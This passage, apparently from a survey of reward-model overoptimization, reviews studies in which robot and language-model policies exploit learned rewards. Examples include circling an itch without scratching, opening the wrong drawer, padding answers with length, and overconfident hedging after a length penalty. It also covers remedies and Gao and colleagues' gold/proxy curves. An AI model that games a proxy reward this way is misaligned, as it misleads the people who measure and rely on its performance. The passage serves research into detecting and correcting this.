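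In Itch Scratching, the reward model put too much weight on two of the arm's joint commands and used a signed distance, and the robot circled the end of its arm near the itch without scratching it. Scratching only counts when the tool touches the spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard, so no single input indicates success. Neither more data nor a larger network solved the task. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a ready-made input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

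### Training states and visited states

If the reward model is accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere, the optimized policy should visit states unlike those in the data. To check this, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data, then used its output to estimate the KL divergence between them, summed over both directions. The estimate was usually higher where behaviour was worse. In Feeding, label errors raised it from 4.7 to 13.2. An exception was the largest Reacher dataset, where label errors lowered the estimate slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7.

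A more direct test compares the reward model with the true reward on each set of states. Tien and colleagues did this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes potential shaping, meaning bonuses for progress that cancel out along a path and so don't affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −1. The table gives their measured distances from the true reward, with the approximate correlation in brackets.

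| Reward model | On training states | On states visited by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Fitted to noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

In both comparisons, the reward model that matches the true reward more closely on training states matches it less closely on the states the policy visited. The differences are small for noisy labels, and a correlation of 0.95 hardly explains a collapse in behaviour. The comparison of network sizes is much stronger evidence, because the larger network's score was unrelated to the true reward on visited states.

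*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* had reported that EPIC is robust to the choice of states and predicts how well a trained policy will do. The robustness test used states from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. None of these policies was exploiting the reward model's errors, so the two findings are compatible. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's step for removing shaping evaluates the reward model outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The column for training states therefore also reflects some of these inaccurate values.

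### Noisy labels, missing inputs and two failed remedies

To study label errors, Tien and colleagues simulated an annotator who chooses at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This annotator mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the pairs, but policy performance dropped sharply. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the drop, because it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Across the noise experiments, some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. Adding comparisons with the same error rate made performance worse.

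The experimenters also simulated other annotators, including one who gave less weight to the early part of an attempt and one who flipped a tenth of the labels. All of these errors follow simple rules that the experimenters chose. People may err in ways that depend on what they are looking at, for instance by consistently favouring smooth movements, and a reward model would learn such a preference as if it were part of the task. The experiments don't test for this. They also don't show how often human comparisons would contain patterns like the one-sided approach to the mouth, which depends on how the developer collects the attempts.

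Missing inputs had a larger effect than noise. When the reward model for Feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information to judge the result even though the policy could act well without it. The problem was already visible on the training states, where the EPIC distance was 0.684, which corresponds to almost no correlation. In the same comparison, the policy trained on a reward model with all the food inputs succeeded 97 percent of the time, far above the 60 percent in the main experiment, so the Feeding failure evidently depends on details of the setup.

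Since the policies had drifted away from the data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the drift. They subtracted the classifier's KL estimate from the proxy reward, at four strengths spanning a factor of a thousand. Behaviour got even worse, and they concluded that the penalty had given the policy one more thing to exploit. The classifier was itself a learned model they did not update during training, so it could be wrong about new states, just as the reward model could. The result is therefore weak evidence about the penalty in language-model training, where the trained and reference policies assign exact probabilities to every output and no classifier is needed.

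A more natural remedy is to collect comparisons on what the optimized policy does. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues did this for fifty rounds. In each round they added ten new attempts by the latest policy, labelled them with the true reward, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy's true reward remained poor. A modest supply of fresh labels was not enough here, though they tried only one schedule, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

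### When the data cannot separate two explanations

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti later built a misleading correlation into the data on purpose, using six small grid-world tasks they designed for *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In three of the tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Calm water predicts success in recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. Only attempts that stop in the wrong place show that calm water doesn't always mean success. Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring attempts to at most 10 percent of the data because they reasoned that real datasets contain few costly failures.

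Chance partly determined whether the reward model learned to reward the goal or the water. In one of these tasks, where the robot must avoid lava on the way, the standard method earned an average return of 8.7 over five seeds. The standard deviation was 12.8, because some runs learned the task and others rewarded the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues proposed a method that picks the most informative attempts, has the annotator place them in a single ranking, and derives further comparisons from that ranking. With the same number of questions to the annotator, its return was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate test with 25 seeds, the number of failures fell from six to two. The evidence of improvement is modest (p = 0.08 in both cases), and two of the six tasks showed almost no gain. Standard training still failed on some seeds with 900 comparisons, and needed 1,500 to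 become as consistent as the new method.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a perfect correlation. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. A reward model that scored camera images ranked 83 percent of held-out pairs correctly. When the colours were swapped, it ranked only 17 percent correctly, well below chance, so it was clearly following colour. Training on four tasks together, two of which had a blue cube as the larger one, raised accuracy on the swapped pairs to 53 percent. Adding a stated reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and a loss that ties the score to that reason raised it to 96 percent. However, a program wrote both the labels and the reasons, and real annotators may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out what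 actually influenced their choice.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A reward model can also reward a robot for acting on the wrong object when the model was not trained on data from the task. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are general-purpose reward models that score a robot's attempt from camera frames and a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further but failed to open the middle one.

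The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 percent. Luo and colleagues ran three to five training runs for each reward, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested the resulting policies on 512 fixed starting conditions. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
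| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both learned rewards made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress. Robometer's overall accuracy also hides the problem. Given one success and one failure by the initial policy, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the robot failed by choosing the wrong object, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because in most failures the robot achieves little, and those failures are easy to recognize.

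Mild optimization made both successes and wrong-object failures more common because both scored well above average, as the covariance rule from the two-feature example predicts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32.

The initial policy already produced this exploit in one attempt out of seven, so the optimizer didn't have to discover it, as it did the spinning arm. Policies trained on Robometer and on task completion ended up about equally far from the initial policy, at roughly 2.5 and 2.3 nats per decision, so this distance doesn't identify the exploit. Optimizing less slows the growth in wrong-object failures, but it also yields fewer successes.

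Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict, before training, what would happen in a second task. The goal was to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a decoy stack usually replaced a correct stack, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training on Robometer raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks disappeared.

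Heavier optimization can also reduce successes. In another set of drawer experiments, the optimizer could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot, and it concentrated on the highest-scoring ones. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In a related study with a similar starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, out of about 21,000, were wrong-object failures. Strong selection favours such top-scoring attempts regardless of average scores.

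The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent for the initial policy to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training on task completion. However, all training took place in simulation, and the laboratory cabinet matched the simulated one in size and layout, so the trials provide little evidence about less controlled settings.

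To remove the exploit, Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its original place and rendered the images again. The new images therefore did not show whether the robot had opened the wrong drawer. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. The fix needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore objects to their places and an instruction that names everything the robot is supposed to move.

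## Response length in language-model training

Response length is easy to count and is the best-documented spurious feature in text. Researchers also can't hide it from a reward model that has to process the response, whereas Luo and colleagues could hide the wrong drawer from a reward model by re-rendering the images it scored.

### Why longer answers win

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in about 50,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In data from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

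Much of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, since readers often want an exception mentioned or a step explained, and that takes more words. But a policy can also lengthen its answers by restating the question or repeating its conclusion. Although longer answers are still better on average at moderate lengths, this padding doesn't improve them, so rewarding it is causal Goodhart.

When responses are very long, the failure is extremal. Most questions have a limited amount of relevant information, and once an answer contains it, further text can only repeat it, digress or add mistakes. Added length then lowers quality even if the writer isn't padding, just as moving the spoon forward became counterproductive in Feeding once it had passed the mouth.

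*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints some answers from a policy before and after reinforcement learning. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the original policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph of explanation, some of it wrong. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy's answer was mostly just longer, with seven sentences that also mentioned discomfort, fear of falling, personal choice and medical conditions.

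### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues used three preference datasets to find out how much of the gain came from length. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes. In RLCD, which is synthetic, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts that made one less helpful. For each dataset they fitted a reward model based on LLaMA 7B, then trained a policy of the same size with PPO and a KL penalty.

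| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, they sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average score before and after training within each band. If the policy had learned to write answers that the reward model preferred for reasons other than length, scores would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands.

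The WebGPT figure is imprecise because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both policies. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average at 120 tokens, the share within bands was still only 15 percent. Stack's share is high partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had little to gain by lengthening them.

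Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length formula gives its highest reward when an answer reaches the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained policies' answers with the original policy's. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58 percent of these comparisons on WebGPT, 58 percent on Stack and 63 percent on RLCD. Policies trained on the length formula won 56, 59 and 64 percent, respectively.

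Length alone can't explain the judges' preferences. The longest of eight samples from the original WebGPT policy averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of comparisons, whereas answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Without the KL penalty, training on the formula produced longer answers, averaging 167 tokens, but they won only 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy lengthens its answers by making them more descriptive, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, even a crude reward for length can improve answers when something else prevents padding.

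### A small bias in the labels and a large shift in the outputs

The table shows that setups with more length bias in their labels didn't consistently drift more after training. Answers grew by 130 percent on WebGPT, which had the weakest bias, and by 59 percent on RLCD, which had the strongest. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the length limit restricted growth on Stack. But the WebGPT result shows that even a weak correlation in the labels can lead to large drift.

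The reward model amplifies the length bias in its labels. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer matched the label only 55.7 percent of the time. But among eight sampled answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on average, so length accounted for roughly half of the variation in the score. This was possible because the reward model had learned little else, and it predicted only 61.5 percent of held-out labels correctly. By the covariance rule from the two-feature example, the drift in length depends on the score and only indirectly on the labels.

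Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores for every training pair to see how length came to dominate the score. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. The model had apparently learned to reward length from a small set of easy pairs and applied this to the rest.

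Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.09. The trained policy wrote shorter answers than before training, yet the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

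A reward model can learn a formatting bias from a small number of pairs that differ only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the two answers were identical except for bold text and the bold version won. When these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5 to 88 percent, measured on pairs that differed only in bold text. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent. Because the answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the winning format higher. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how the bias usually arises.

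Answers can also grow longer without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using the change in the policy's log-probability of an answer as an implicit reward. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, applied it to a dialogue dataset in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The trained policy wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the usual range in the data. The labels may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's objective is itself sensitive to length, and its modified version cut output length by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance.

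Whether training lengthens answers also depends on what the labels reward. When Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to harmlessness judgments, its score correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training against this reward model with PPO did not make the answers longer.

A reward model's length bias can look unimportant when the model is used only to pick the best of a few answers. *PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic training dataset for which a reward model chose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won 30.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The correlation between score and length was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length did not dominate the choices. That is a fair conclusion for best-of-five selection,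 but reinforcement learning against the same score could increase length much more.

### A reward model with two heads

A developer could subtract a fixed penalty for every token, but would have to guess its size, and the right size changes as the policy changes. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead separates length from quality while fitting the reward model. The model has two outputs, or heads, which compute a quality score Q and a length score S from the same internal features, and its training loss has three terms.

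1. **Ranking.** The sum Q + S has to predict the annotators' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry formula.
2. **Length.** The loss adds |corr(Q, length)| − corr(S, length), with correlations computed over each batch of training examples. It is lowest, at −1, when S correlates perfectly with length and Q not at all.
3. **Orthogonality.** The loss adds the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, which pushes the heads to read different directions in the feature space.

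Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the orthogonality term and remove the correlation between Q and length, so the method holds the size of both weight vectors constant. After fitting, the developer discards S and trains the policy on Q alone.

The second head matters because the labels do favour longer answers. A penalty on correlation with length would conflict with the ranking loss if there were only one head, because using length improves ranking accuracy. With two heads, S can account for the part of the labels that length explains, and Q can account for the rest.

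Chen, Zhu and colleagues fitted this reward model to 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The correlation between Q and length was −0.03, and the quality head's held-out accuracy was 69.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for an ordinary reward model. The longer answer had won in 66 percent of the test pairs, and on those pairs the quality head was 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 86.8 for the ordinary model. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, the quality head was 45.4 percent accurate, compared with 39.3 for the ordinary model.

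These accuracies imply that the quality head still scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with about 78 percent for the ordinary reward model. Both models favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did. The near-zero correlation doesn't rule this out, because each batch mixes answers to many prompts, and a score can be uncorrelated with length across prompts but still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

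However, the policies trained on the quality head improved. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and compared them at equal average length, using GPT-4 as the judge. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality head beat the best ones trained on the ordinary reward model, even when those were trained with a length penalty and capped rewards. Eight college students who compared answers from policies with similar average lengths also preferred those from the quality-head policies, by a wider margin when answers were longer. However, the students had been instructed to value brevity.

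### Removing features without naming them

The two-headed design removes only a feature the developer has named, and nobody can list every feature in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the list to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt, all of which a program can count.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid relying on a list of spurious features. Their method compresses the reward model's internal features into two sets of numbers, one intended for the causes of human preference and the other for everything else. The score depends only on the causal set, and a penalty discourages that set from carrying more information than necessary. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from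 the non-causal set, but its training signal is reversed for the network that produces the set, so that network learns to make the predictions fail. The two sets together must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original features.

Yang and colleagues report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy on mathematics and dialogue tasks. The objective doesn't guarantee these improvements, because the method in effect separates information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, and spurious features predict the labels by definition. Length helps predict the labels, so the reversed signal pushes it out of the non-causal set, and it tends to end up in the causal set because reconstruction still depends on it. The penalty on excess information can remove length only if other features already explain the same choices.

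### Remedies that overshoot or move the problem

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias by curating their data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477. An older reward model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones penalized it, so they more often preferred the incorrect answer to the wordy correct one.

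To correct this, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before computing the score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model without lowering their accuracy. The study also found a bias against hedging. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

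A length penalty can add to a reward model's bias against hedges, because hedges take up words. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They used three values of λ with four random seeds each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

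Without the length penalty (λ = 0), confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the change. The mechanism is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, but shorter answers might also leave the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

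Retraining a reward model to remove other biases can have a similar side effect on formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a version that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

Measuring length bias across a fixed dataset can miss changes that a correction causes among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended with negative correlations, and in three of them the correlation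 was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, so these are the correlations that affect it. With one reward model, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no measurement on a fixed dataset can show whether a correction worked, even if the dataset includes the true reward of every answer. They constructed a single reward model, correction and dataset, then four reference policies for which optimization leads to four different results: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection. Every measurement on the dataset is the same in all four cases. A developer therefore has to optimize against the corrected reward model and check length, confidence and other features in the resulting outputs. None of the 30 published studies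 of corrections they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

### When the extra length is an improvement

Some of the added length is useful, as the magnet answer shows. If raters want fuller answers, a policy that writes them has improved, and its extra length is not evidence of an exploit. Length-controlled evaluation addresses this objection by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

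Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate this with a regression. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The regression predicts the judge's choice as

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function converts the sum of three terms into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term measures how good the model is overall, and the instruction term measures how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate.

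The length correction makes the benchmark harder to exploit. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9 percent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the two figures were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for the improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected score is free of length bias.

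The regression doesn't separate useful length from padding. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more information, the length term captures that advantage and the correction removes it. A gain that survives the correction is therefore good evidence of improvement beyond length, but readers might still have benefited from one that disappears. Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 won 30.3 percent of comparisons when asked for detail and 18.2 percent when asked to be concise. The gap could come from leftover bias or from the detailed answers being better.

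Comparing policies at the same length gives more direct evidence that much of the extra text is unnecessary. Park and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that had a length penalty and a weaker pull toward the reference policy, set so that both produced answers of the same length. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the policies trained with the length penalty had win rates nearly 20 percent higher on dialogue and nearly 15 percent higher on summaries. These policies were also further from the reference policy in KL divergence, so the extra change had improved something other than length.

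## Gold and proxy reward models: the measured curves

Human judgments are expensive, so few experiments track true quality throughout training. Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score is the true reward by definition, so they could compute it for as many outputs as they wanted.

### A reward model in place of people

The large model, which they call the *gold* reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models on human feedback. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons and held out a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy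 against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of 1.

The labels contain no mistakes, because the gold model's preferences are the standard. Any shortfall in gold score therefore comes from the proxy's limited size and data, or from how the optimizer uses it. The design leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. If the gold model favours long answers and the proxy copies that bias, the copied bias counts as accurate. Leo Gao wrote in an online discussion of the results that this gap may well contain most of the difficulty.

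One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so its scores are imperfect too. Scores for a single question fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

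### Two formulas for the rise and fall

On average, the gold score rises and then falls as optimization continues, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Moving a standard normal distribution by m costs m²/2 nats, so d is roughly a measure of distance travelled. They found that two short formulas fit the gain R in gold score:

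best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β take different values in the two formulas and depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of exponential tilting.)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βd. The gain returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

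The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 0.89 |
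| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.84 |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

With these numbers, best-of-16 already achieves about four fifths of the largest possible best-of-n gain. The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who goes from 1,000 samples to 60,000 wastes a lot of computation but loses only 0.05 points of gold score. Reinforcement learning can lower the gold score far more because it can move the policy much further from its starting point.

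Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. This is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data, since many curves with two free coefficients would fit a single hump. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They tested whether fits to the early part of each run predicted the later part, but they already had the later data when they chose the formula.

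That formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. Gao and colleagues didn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score either. It looks almost linear in d, but a linear fit doesn't predict it well.

### The same curve from two features

The two-feature reward model produces the best-of-n formula exactly if quality is normally distributed and has no ceiling. With t for the strength of tilting, the KL divergence in that version is 0.52t² nats and the true gain is 1.04t − 0.002t². Replacing t with d/√0.52 gives

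R(d) = d × (1.442 − 0.00385d)

The proxy gain is 1.442d, a straight line with the same initial slope as the gold curve. The two curves differ only by the gold curve's quadratic term.

Tilting is the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here it gives the formula for best-of-n. The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula therefore probably comes from how PPO moves a policy in practice, with much of the movement unrelated to the reward.

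The linear term is not specific to this example. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if a reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the normal distribution that bounds the tails. The proxy in the two-feature model has a variance of 1.04, and √(2 × 1.04) is 1.442, so tilting gains as much proxy reward as any method could. A better algorithm can't beat the square root, though a reward with heavier tails can.

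A single peak can also occur when the features are not normally distributed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward changes direction at most once as n or the strength of tilting increases. If average true reward always increases with the proxy score, more selection always raises true reward. Otherwise, true reward may rise and then fall or, less intuitively, fall and then rise.

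### What the coefficients may mean

Gao and colleagues relate their two coefficients, α and β, to different forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line, and the linear part of the gold score rises with slope α. They attribute the gap between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart, since noise in the proxy uses up a fixed share of the optimization. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the β term bends the gold curve down as outputs move away from the training data.

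The two-feature model illustrates this if we add independent normal noise to the proxy with variance 1.04, the same as the variance of its useful part. The proxy's slope rises to 2.04 and α falls to 1.02, so α is half the slope, as the regressional identity requires. But β also falls by half, to 0.0019, because half of the KL divergence now goes into moving the noise instead of quality and detail. So even in a model that fits this interpretation perfectly, β depends on the noise as well as on the missing quadratic term.

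The falling curves show that independent, normally distributed noise isn't the whole explanation, since with such noise the gold score would never fall. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution might also produce a fall, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the cause. They also point out that the curves look very similar in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments, where the proxy omits things of value but contains no spurious feature.

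In the reinforcement-learning formula, the division between the two terms depends on the unit used for KL divergence. Using bits instead of nats multiplies d by a constant. The logarithm turns that constant into an addition to the linear term, so α changes relative to the proxy's slope even though the policies and their scores stay the same. In the best-of-n formula, changing the unit only rescales each term's coefficient.

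Nobody traced the fall to a particular property of the answers. When a reader asked about qualitative trends under heavy optimization, leogao replied that the team had not done much qualitative analysis. When another reader doubted that Goodhart effects should separate so neatly, leogao answered that part of the regressional effect can be separated cleanly, but that the rest is "a bit blurry". By contrast, the experiments with simulated robots identify the spurious inputs but do not give a formula for when the damage begins.

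### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies led to higher peaks in gold score. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β fell as proxies grew. Gao and colleagues read the falling β as a gradual improvement in robustness. If so, larger reward models delay overoptimization, but no particular size prevents it.

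More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal losses were equally robust to optimization, whether they had reached that loss through size or through data.

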